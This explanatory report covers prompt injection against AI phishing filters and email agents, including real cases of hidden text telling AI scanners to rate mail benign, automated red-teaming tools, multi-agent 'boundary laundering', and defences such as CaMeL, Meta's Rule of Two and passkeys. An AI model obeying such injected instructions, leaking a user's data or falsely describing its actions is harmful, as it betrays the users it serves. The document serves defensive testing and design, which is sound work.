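The low false positive rate was also partly an artefact of the test data, because the link's domain matched the sender's in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. In practice, colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls on other companies' sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.

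Another prompt included a warning that a match could be deceptive and allowed the models to block a suspicious email anyway. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails rose to 76.7%, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. With the same prompt, DeepSeek v3.2 caught nearly all 73 but blocked 80% of legitimate mail. An operator therefore has to test its combination of prompt and model on mail like its own.

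Litvak concludes that prompts alone can't solve the problem, because a model reading an email lacks information about who registered a domain or when. One model described an attacker's domain as established. A further test adds little support for this conclusion. Ten of the matching-domain emails got past three models 70–90% of the time, but Litvak had chosen those ten because they had already got past the same models with the same prompt.

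### Text aimed at filters in real attacks

In August 2025, an analyst called Anurag documented a phishing email that warned Gmail users of an expiring password, according to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*. The email also contained hidden text, which *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) places in the plain-text part of the message. The text contained instructions for an AI reader to reason at length, apparently to distract it from classifying the email. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) says these instructions could distract an AI system but does not report that they did.

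A fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025 was more direct. It contained hidden instructions for any language model to classify the email as benign, along with irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that detect language. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* attributes the discovery to the security company StrongestLayer. The instructions make the sender's aim unusually clear, but they don't show that any scanner followed them.

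The best-documented case involves a model that reviews advertisements. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes 24 attempts on that page to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The attempts hid or encoded much the same message in different ways, and labels in the page's code identified the techniques. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker, although the report uses the word "bypass" in a heading.

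Padding seems to be more common than explicit instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, describe a fake cloud-storage warning from 2026 with hidden text from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance notice with a hidden passage from a romance novel. Sublime's product caught both. They say they see openly worded injections less than 1% of the time, but don't specify what the percentage covers. Wescott told IT Brew that he had found a few dozen unique cases of padding in one week but added, "We did not see it work." Padding that worked might have gone unnoticed, though.

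OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary of findings by the security company Barracuda, reports a much larger number, over one million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text intended to get past filters. The summary reports that AI defences failed to detect the threats effectively, but it gives no success rate and doesn't compare these emails with similar ones that lacked the hidden text.

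### Limiting what the text can change

An operator can first limit the screening model to returning a verdict. If the model can't open links, send mail or read other messages, and its prompt contains no secrets, a successful injection gains the attacker only a wrong verdict. Litvak's agents lacked this protection because their verdict also determined whether they would proceed with the links. A wrong verdict may still be all a phisher wants, since the message then reaches the intended victim.

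A fixed output format, such as a single field that must be "phishing" or "legitimate", helps against attacks that make the model's answer unusable. Koide and colleagues found cases where a model's explanation mentioned signs of phishing but its output was unusable. If software flags anything that produces a refusal or an invalid answer, those attacks no longer help the phisher. But a fixed format doesn't stop an attack that makes the model answer "legitimate". When Koide and colleagues gave models the simpler task of deciding whether a page asked for credentials, injections still succeeded on 2.5–25% of 40 pages, depending on the model. Flagging every refusal also lets an outsider block legitimate mail if they can get text that provokes a refusal quoted in it.

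A small classifier can check a message for injections before the screening model reads it. The classifier only produces a score, so text in the message can't give it a new task. Many injections are also conspicuous enough to count as evidence of phishing. The classifier would probably miss the Adidas padding, which contains no instructions, and it is also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which proposes a lightweight check for an email assistant, assumes that attackers will observe the assistant's responses and refine their attempts.

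Software can also search for hidden text. Microsoft (2026) describes searching email for invisible characters, which can carry instructions to a model and which attackers can also use to disguise keywords from a detector. An operator who removes a message's formatting should also remove the hidden passages or tell the model which ones were hidden, because models in Khodayari and colleagues' web tests followed injections most often in plain text. Hidden text alone doesn't prove an attack, since many marketing emails contain a hidden line for the inbox preview.

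Wording can't change signals from outside the message text, such as the age of a domain, the sender's history with the recipient and the page a link finally opens. Sublime's product caught the fake cloud-storage warning partly because it came from a first-time sender and contained suspicious links. The operator should combine these signals with the model's verdict in ordinary software, because a model that reads them in its prompt might also believe a false statement in the email that a security system has verified the sender. A cautious rule is

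final score = max(text score, score from other signals)

where a higher score means more suspicion. An injection that reduces the text score to zero then leaves the other score unchanged. The cost is that the model can't correct a false alarm caused by the other signals.

Those signals can fail when the attacker uses someone else's good reputation. The password-stealing campaign that Microsoft (2025) analysed was sent from a small business's hacked email account. One remaining clue was that the sender and the visible recipient were the same, with the real targets in the blind-copy field, but people also send legitimate group emails this way. Domain age also doesn't help when a phishing page is hosted on a well-known service such as Google Docs or GitHub Pages, as many of the pages behind Litvak's test emails were.

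## How should a team attack its own defences, and use what it finds?

A team should start with an attacker's goal, try to achieve it through every route that untrusted text can take, and test each fix with attacks that weren't used to design it. The number of successful attacks a team finds is a poor measure of progress. In one experiment, an agent trained on the larger of two collections of attacks was easier to hijack than one trained on the smaller. For phishing, a team has to test its mail filter and its staff separately. Training staff seems to help very little.

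### Starting from the attacker's goal

Running a list of known injections through a detector measures the detector's recall on that list. But an attacker evades the detector to get something else, such as a contract, a payment or a password. Testers who write down that goal first will try anything that might achieve it, including a polite message that no list of injections would contain.

The testers also need to know every way an outsider's text can reach the model. For a browser agent, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and their attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any web page.

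Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is something the owner can replace quickly, such as the random string in known-answer detection. A classifier's parameters are a poor key because replacing them requires training a new classifier.

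Researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know the defence and for attackers who revise their attack after each failure, but these are separate advantages. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, call the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". A thorough test includes both, since Nasr and colleagues' search program beat the MELON defence more often when it had a description of it.

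An attack counts as successful only if it achieves the attacker's goal, so an injection that gets past the detector has still failed if the agent ignores it. Testers should check what the agent did rather than what it reported, because a model can warn about an injection and still follow it in the same answer.

### One email assistant from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that can search a user's mailbox, summarise messages, draft replies and send them. A classifier screens incoming messages, and the assistant asks the user to confirm before it writes to a new address. The testers choose one goal, to get a confidential contract out of the mailbox.

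The team fills a test mailbox with invented correspondence, including a fake contract with a unique reference number, and sets up an outside email address. The attack succeeds if the contract arrives at that address, so nobody has to judge whether an answer looks suspicious. Before attacking, the team gives the assistant 100 ordinary requests and records how many it completes, so that they can tell later whether a fix has made it worse at ordinary work.

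The testers then list the places where a stranger's text can appear: the sender's display name, the subject line, the visible and hidden parts of the body, quoted messages, attachments, calendar invitations and pages behind links. They check whether the classifier receives the same text as the assistant from each place. If the classifier reads only message bodies, but the assistant also reads the descriptions in calendar invitations, the testers have found a gap before writing any injection.

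The testers get the system prompt, the classifier and its threshold, and up to 200 attempts for each combination of route and user request. After each attempt, they record where the attack ended and revise it.

| Where the attempt ended | What the defenders learn |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocked the message | The detector caught this version |
| The assistant read the injection and ignored it | The detector missed it, and only the model's training helped |
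| The assistant tried to send the contract and had to ask the user | One safeguard was left |
| The contract arrived outside | Every safeguard failed |

Suppose the 60th attempt succeeds. The injection came in a calendar invitation, and the assistant sent the contract without asking for confirmation, because the user had once written to the testers' address. The defenders have two faults to correct. The classifier doesn't scan invitations, and the confirmation rule exempts anyone the user has ever written to. Adding the injection's wording to the classifier's training data wouldn't correct either fault.

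After the fix, the testers replay the successful attack, reworded versions of it, and attacks that use different techniques on the same route. The defenders should not see this last group in advance, because a classifier trained on those attacks might recognise them without having learned to detect unfamiliar ones. The testers also repeat the 100 ordinary requests and add genuine invitations, which often contain instructions for the people attending. Then they attack the corrected assistant again with a full budget, since a fix can create a new weakness.

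A test with no successful attacks still leaves some doubt, just as 18 legitimate emails were too few to establish Claude's false-positive rate. If attacks fail in every one of 40 randomly chosen scenarios, their true success rate could still be as high as 7%. If they fail in 300 such scenarios, the upper limit is about 1%.

### When more attacks made a weaker agent

Developers often use an automated attacker to collect injections that work, then train the agent to ignore them. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training data. It compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, rewarding it when the agent carries out the injected task.

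PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 training tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. The team trained copies of the agent on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markup separating the parts of a conversation. The other two were search programs that could revise an injection about 250 times.

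The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column covers a collection made with PIPETTE, the team's own tool. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to copy what it does when no injection is present, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

| Agent and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
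|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those the gap was only one or two tasks. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third, 19 against 11. If we treat those as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. So there is no sign that PISmith's extra attacks helped much, but the test is too small to show that its collection is worse.

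He and colleagues think that both tools kept rewording a few techniques. Once a tool finds one that works, such as falsely claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn the same reward by using it on the next task. Both tools have features meant to keep the attacks varied, but these respond to differences in wording rather than in technique. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied its variety measure by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

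Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest numbers in the table but damaged the agents most. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and 15–16% after fine-tuning on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith.

### Rewarding a new technique

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. For each successful injection, a language model writes a short explanation of how the text diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program condenses these explanations into a catalogue of up to 32 techniques. Another model rates how fully the catalogue explains each new injection, and the extra reward is

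r = s × (1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and E runs from 0 (the catalogue explains nothing about the attack) to 1 (it explains everything). A reworded version of a known technique has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The program updates the catalogue regularly, so a new technique stops earning the reward once the catalogue includes it.

To test their explanation, He and colleagues measured how well each tool's catalogue explained ChatInject, which none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, the average E levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer and stopped improving early for PISmith, but reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were also the most resistant in all four comparisons. However, PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, so its size may have contributed as well as its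 variety. The team hasn't checked the ratings against human judgement and doesn't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent has to consider whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole run, so an agent that stops halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE adds a score for each token t that the agent produces:

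log [ P(t | told to ignore the injection) / P(t | told to obey the injection) ]

A positive score means the token is more typical of an agent ignoring the injection, and training makes such tokens more likely. Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks when trained this way, compared with 35% after standard reinforcement learning on the same attacks.

### PIPETTE under fixed and adaptive attack

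On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, PIPETTE reduced the average success rate from 33% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Some other defences also stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents using them completed far less of the user's work. The following results are for ChatInject on Qwen3-4B, over 420 combinations of user task and injected task. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text.

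| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% |

PromptGuard stopped five more attacks than PIPETTE, but with it the agent completed 176 fewer user tasks. When PromptGuard flags a tool result, the agent loses the whole result, including the data it needed.

He and colleagues ran the adaptive test on three models, with the same 40 tasks as before. The table shows how many tasks the stronger of two search programs hijacked. Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of program.

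| Agent | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | not tested | 4 |

These are large improvements, especially on the two bigger models. The team chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results don't estimate the rate over all tasks. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, so a stronger attacker might do better.

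The test also falls short of Kerckhoffs's principle. He et al. assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their search programs received no description of PIPETTE and learned only from the agent's behaviour. PIPETTE collected its training attacks from the unprotected agent in a single round, so it couldn't find weaknesses that exist only in the trained agent.

A buyer can apply the same reasoning to a vendor's claims. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends asking how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how well the agent held up against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

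### Continuous red-teaming at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI runs a similar loop on Atlas. Its attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft. This gives it an advantage over real attackers, because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outside users.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. By December 2025, OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The company also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring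 and other safeguards. OpenAI doesn't give a success rate before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated attacker for Gemini because searching for attacks by hand was slow. According to SecurityWeek, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. This result shows how far fixed tests had understated the risk, but it doesn't measure how much the programme improved Gemini. Google DeepMind then used the attacks it had found to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions and carry out the user's request.

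In 2026, Google described a continuing programme that uses both human and automated testers for Gemini in Workspace, its office software. A machine-written summary, daily.dev's *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also mentions rewards for outside researchers and a 75% increase in synthetic training data generation. That figure measures only the amount of data, and PISmith's results are a reason not to assume that more data brings more protection. He and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2026 report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as an example of combining automated red-teaming with training.

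### Testing a phishing filter with matched messages

A team can attack its own mail filter by sending phishing to test mailboxes that nobody uses. It learns the most by sending pairs of messages that differ in one respect. For example, to find out whether AI rewriting helps phishing get through, the team could have a model rewrite 200 phishing messages, then send both versions of each from similar senders with the same harmless link. In other rounds, it could keep the wording and change the age of the sender's domain or the type of attachment.

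Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Filter catches the rewritten version | Filter misses the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter catches the original | 150 | 24 |
| Filter misses the original | 6 | 20 |

Recall falls from 87% to 78% when the messages are rewritten. Rewriting makes no difference in 170 of the pairs. In the other 30, the filter catches only the original 24 times and only the rewritten version 6 times. If rewriting had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. The team should also compare original and rewritten versions of genuine messages, because the filter may treat rewritten legitimate mail differently too.

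Chen and colleagues' rewriting test had a similar design but covered text detectors, not complete mail filters. A complete filter may react to the test itself, for example by blocking the second of two similar messages, so the team should send the versions in random order and leave time between them.

Simulated phishing measures how staff respond to messages, not whether filters catch them. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. Its security team configured Office 365 to let the simulated messages through. In each of two months, the team got this setting wrong for one group, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. Another mistake let Microsoft's software open some of the links, so the researchers had to exclude those visits from the count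 of staff clicks.

A click rate from such a simulation therefore applies only to messages that have already passed the filter. To estimate the real danger, a team needs both tests:

clicks per 1,000 messages sent = 1,000 × share that passes the filter × share of recipients who click

If 1% of the copies of a phishing lure pass the filter and 30% of the people who receive one click on it, the attacker gets 3 clicks per 1,000 messages sent. A less tempting lure that only 2% click on gets 4 if 20% of its copies pass. A team that looked only at click rates in its staff simulation would wrongly treat the first lure as the greater threat.

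### Does training staff help?

The trial at UC San Diego Health covered 19,789 staff and ten lures over eight months. The organisation randomly assigned staff to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page, while those in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently people had completed their annual security training and whether they clicked.

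The choice of lure affected click rates much more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation message before a training course and the password message afterwards might credit the course with the large drop in clicks. By the end of the trial, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, so avoiding one lure did not mean a person would avoid the next.

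The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of sessions. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who received one but did not complete it. Those who completed it may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who closed it.

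Earlier trials of phishing training also found little or no benefit. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and others, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff. In a smaller study by the same group, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

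A company that relies on its own click logs can also misjudge which staff need help. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 records from 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked in one simulation clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap seems to come from lasting differences between people, such as technical knowledge or job pressure. The team estimates that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

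The effect largely disappeared when the training page appealed to emotion or explicitly encouraged reporting, and it grew slightly when the page pointed out warning signs in the email. But each campaign had its own page and its own lure, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the lure's.

Companies that sell training disagree with the sceptics. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* claims that groups tested weekly reduced risk 2.74 times as effectively as those tested less than once a quarter. In the SC Media column *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*, KnowBe4's Roger Grimes says the company sees no such failure among customers who train and test staff at least monthly. He adds that fewer than 3% of its customers have had a data breach while they were customers.

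These figures are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because customers choose how often to train and test, and those who do so often may also be more careful in other ways. UC San Diego Health also tested its staff about once a month and used KnowBe4's material for its annual course. But only people who clicked received further training, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from training all staff monthly, as Grimes recommends.

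A simulation can still be useful for measuring how many people report a suspicious message, because one early report can let the security team remove a real attack from everyone's mailbox. In the university's campaigns, staff reported 5.6% of the messages. Those who had reported one simulation reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else.

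## What should limit the damage when detection fails?

The surest way to limit damage is to withhold powers from the agent, because an injection can't use a tool the agent doesn't have. Strict limits work no matter how the attacker words the injection, but agents under them complete fewer tasks and can still give users false information. For phishing, the closest equivalents are logins that work only on the real site and payment checks that don't rely on the message.

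### The confused deputy

Security engineers often assume that some attack will succeed and ask what the attacker could do next. After a successful prompt injection, the attacker can usually do whatever the agent can. This makes the agent a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority.

Norm Hardy described the standard example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory, which also held the billing file. A user with no access to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. An operating system can prevent this by checking the user's permissions, not the compiler's, when the user names a file.

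A language model can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out, so an agent may obey an email that tells it to forward a bank statement. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that organisations should manage the risk instead of expecting to eliminate it. He wants developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

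### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its job requires. An agent that logs in with its user's account can do everything the user can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised.

David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to a company can't search its mailboxes, so a model reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to search them either.

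Software outside the model has to enforce limits on what the model can do, because an injected instruction could override a system prompt that forbids sending attachments. Least privilege, which means giving the model only the permissions it needs, doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions it keeps. The user also loses every task that requires a permission that was removed.

### One injection, two agents

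Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. One message contains an injection that tells the agent to find the latest bank statement and send it to an outside address. The detector misses the injection, and the model follows it.

The first agent can read and send mail, so it searches the mailbox, opens the statement and sends it, and nobody can get it back. The attacker could also have used this agent to send phishing emails to the user's contacts from the user's real address.

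The second agent uses the same model and mailbox but has no tool for sending. The injection takes over this agent too, but the agent can only find the statement, not send it. At worst, it copies the statement into the summary, which only the user sees, so the attacker gets nothing.

An attacker who expects a read-only agent can target its summary instead. The injection could make the agent leave out a fraud warning from the bank or falsely report that a supplier has a new account number. The attacker would then be exploiting the user's authority to make payments, which the agent lacks.

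A read-only agent may also have less obvious ways to send data. If the mail program loads web images that appear in the agent's answer, it sends each image's address to an outside server, and the address can contain text from the mailbox. Opening a web page can leak text in the same way. The developer has to close these routes too before the agent is really read-only.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents in general. It lists three properties:

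- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email agent. The last column of the table lists some of the gaps each one leaves.

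| Properties kept | Restriction | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from anyone new | A trusted sender forwards an injection or loses control of their account |
| A and C | The agent has no real private data, as in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox | The agent sends spam |
| A and B | The agent sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to strangers | The summary is false, or the user approves a draft without reading it |

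An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injection it picked up on the web is still in its context but can no longer make the agent send data out.

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences and as a supplement to least privilege. It doesn't report how many tasks agents can no longer complete under the rule. The rule is hardest to apply to background jobs that need all three properties when nobody is available to approve each step.

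### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but untrusted text goes only to a reader, which has no tools. When the reader summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a label. The planner can use the label to have the software display the summary, without receiving the summary's text.

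An injection in the email can therefore corrupt the summary but can't give the planner a new task. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this is still not enough. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The planner correctly decides to look up both and send the document. But the reader has to extract the address from the notes, and an injection there can make it return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the wrong person.

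### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this flaw. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program fetches the notes, uses the reader to extract the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it. A custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time.

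The interpreter attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, these record where the value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). If the program computes z from x and y, a safe rule for combining the tags is

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

So z counts as untrusted if either input was, and only people who may read both inputs may read z. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and its tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for email might be

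allow send(r, d) only if r ∈ readers(d)

where r is the recipient and d is the document. If an injection has replaced Bob's address with an outsider's, the interpreter refuses to send the document, because the outsider isn't among its permitted readers. A less strict policy could ask the user to approve any recipient who isn't already trusted.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) works through a similar case with a formal model of such agents. An injection in an email can't change the subject or body of the outgoing message, because the plan fixed both. The recipient's address, which the reader took from the email, stays marked as untrusted.

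Separating the planner from the reader gives control-flow integrity, meaning untrusted text can't add a tool call that the plan didn't contain. The policies protect the data passed to each call, but someone has to write and maintain them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says even he finds such policies hard to think through. The interpreter also has a known gap. If an untrusted value determines whether a line runs, a variable can keep its trusted tag even though its value now depends on untrusted data.

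### When one agent instructs another

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent fetched the details from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection, and another sent the summary.

The first two agents followed their plans exactly as they would have without the injection. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the sending agent, whose planner treats the coordinator's instructions as the user's. That planner treated the injection as part of its task and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any system of two or more such agents is vulnerable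 to it if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving planner can't see. They tested it on five models with 949 attacked tasks each. Attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

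The tests used no data policies, so the results cover only control flow. They also used a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these without CaMeL, but it did far worse against the revised injections in the BrowseSafe-Adapt tests.

### What fixed plans cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but 112 tasks are too few to be certain of a difference that small.

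Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued without accounting for the change.

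Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice covers the page. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

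They also remained vulnerable to what the team calls branch steering, in which an attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click it. Policies do little to prevent this, because the command to click a point on the screen looks the same whether the click closes a notice, deletes a file or opens a malicious site.

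### Asking a person

Several of these designs pause for the user's approval before a risky action. If software enforces the pause, the agent can't act until the user answers, but a user who isn't paying attention may still approve a harmful action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During each session, the testing company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

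Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers in this experiment refused six of those it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic alternative. The experiment also involved programming commands, and a person might examine an unexpected payment more closely. But the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. An email agent might ask only before it writes to a new address or sends an attachment. Ordinary software should add the recipient and file name to the request, because a hijacked model could describe the action falsely.

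### Lockdown Mode

A restricted mode removes risky features for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI announced one for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and restricts images from the web. It mostly removes property C of Meta's rule. Users can no longer do some kinds of work at all, such as having an agent book a trip, and OpenAI gives no figure for the effect on other tasks.

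An injection in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, because connected apps may let it out. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps stay available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they are sure no attacker can see the result. A comment on a shared document, for example, could expose data to anyone who can open the document. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

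### Logins, payments and senders

A company can limit what an attacker gains when employees read a phishing message and act on it, even though it can't stop them from doing so.

A passkey protects a login even when a phishing email fools the user. When the user registers with a website, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's domain. The site stores the public key, and the user keeps the private key. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser gives the device the domain of the connected site. The device signs the challenge only if it has a key for that domain. It has no key for a fake site with a similar address, and the user has no password to type, so the attacker gets nothing they can use to log in. A one-time code from a phone is weaker because the user can type it into the fake site, and the attacker can pass it on to the real one.

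Passkeys fail if the site still accepts a password, or if a help desk resets the account for a persuasive caller. They also can't help once malware has stolen a logged-in session. For users, the main inconvenience is recovering their accounts after losing a device.

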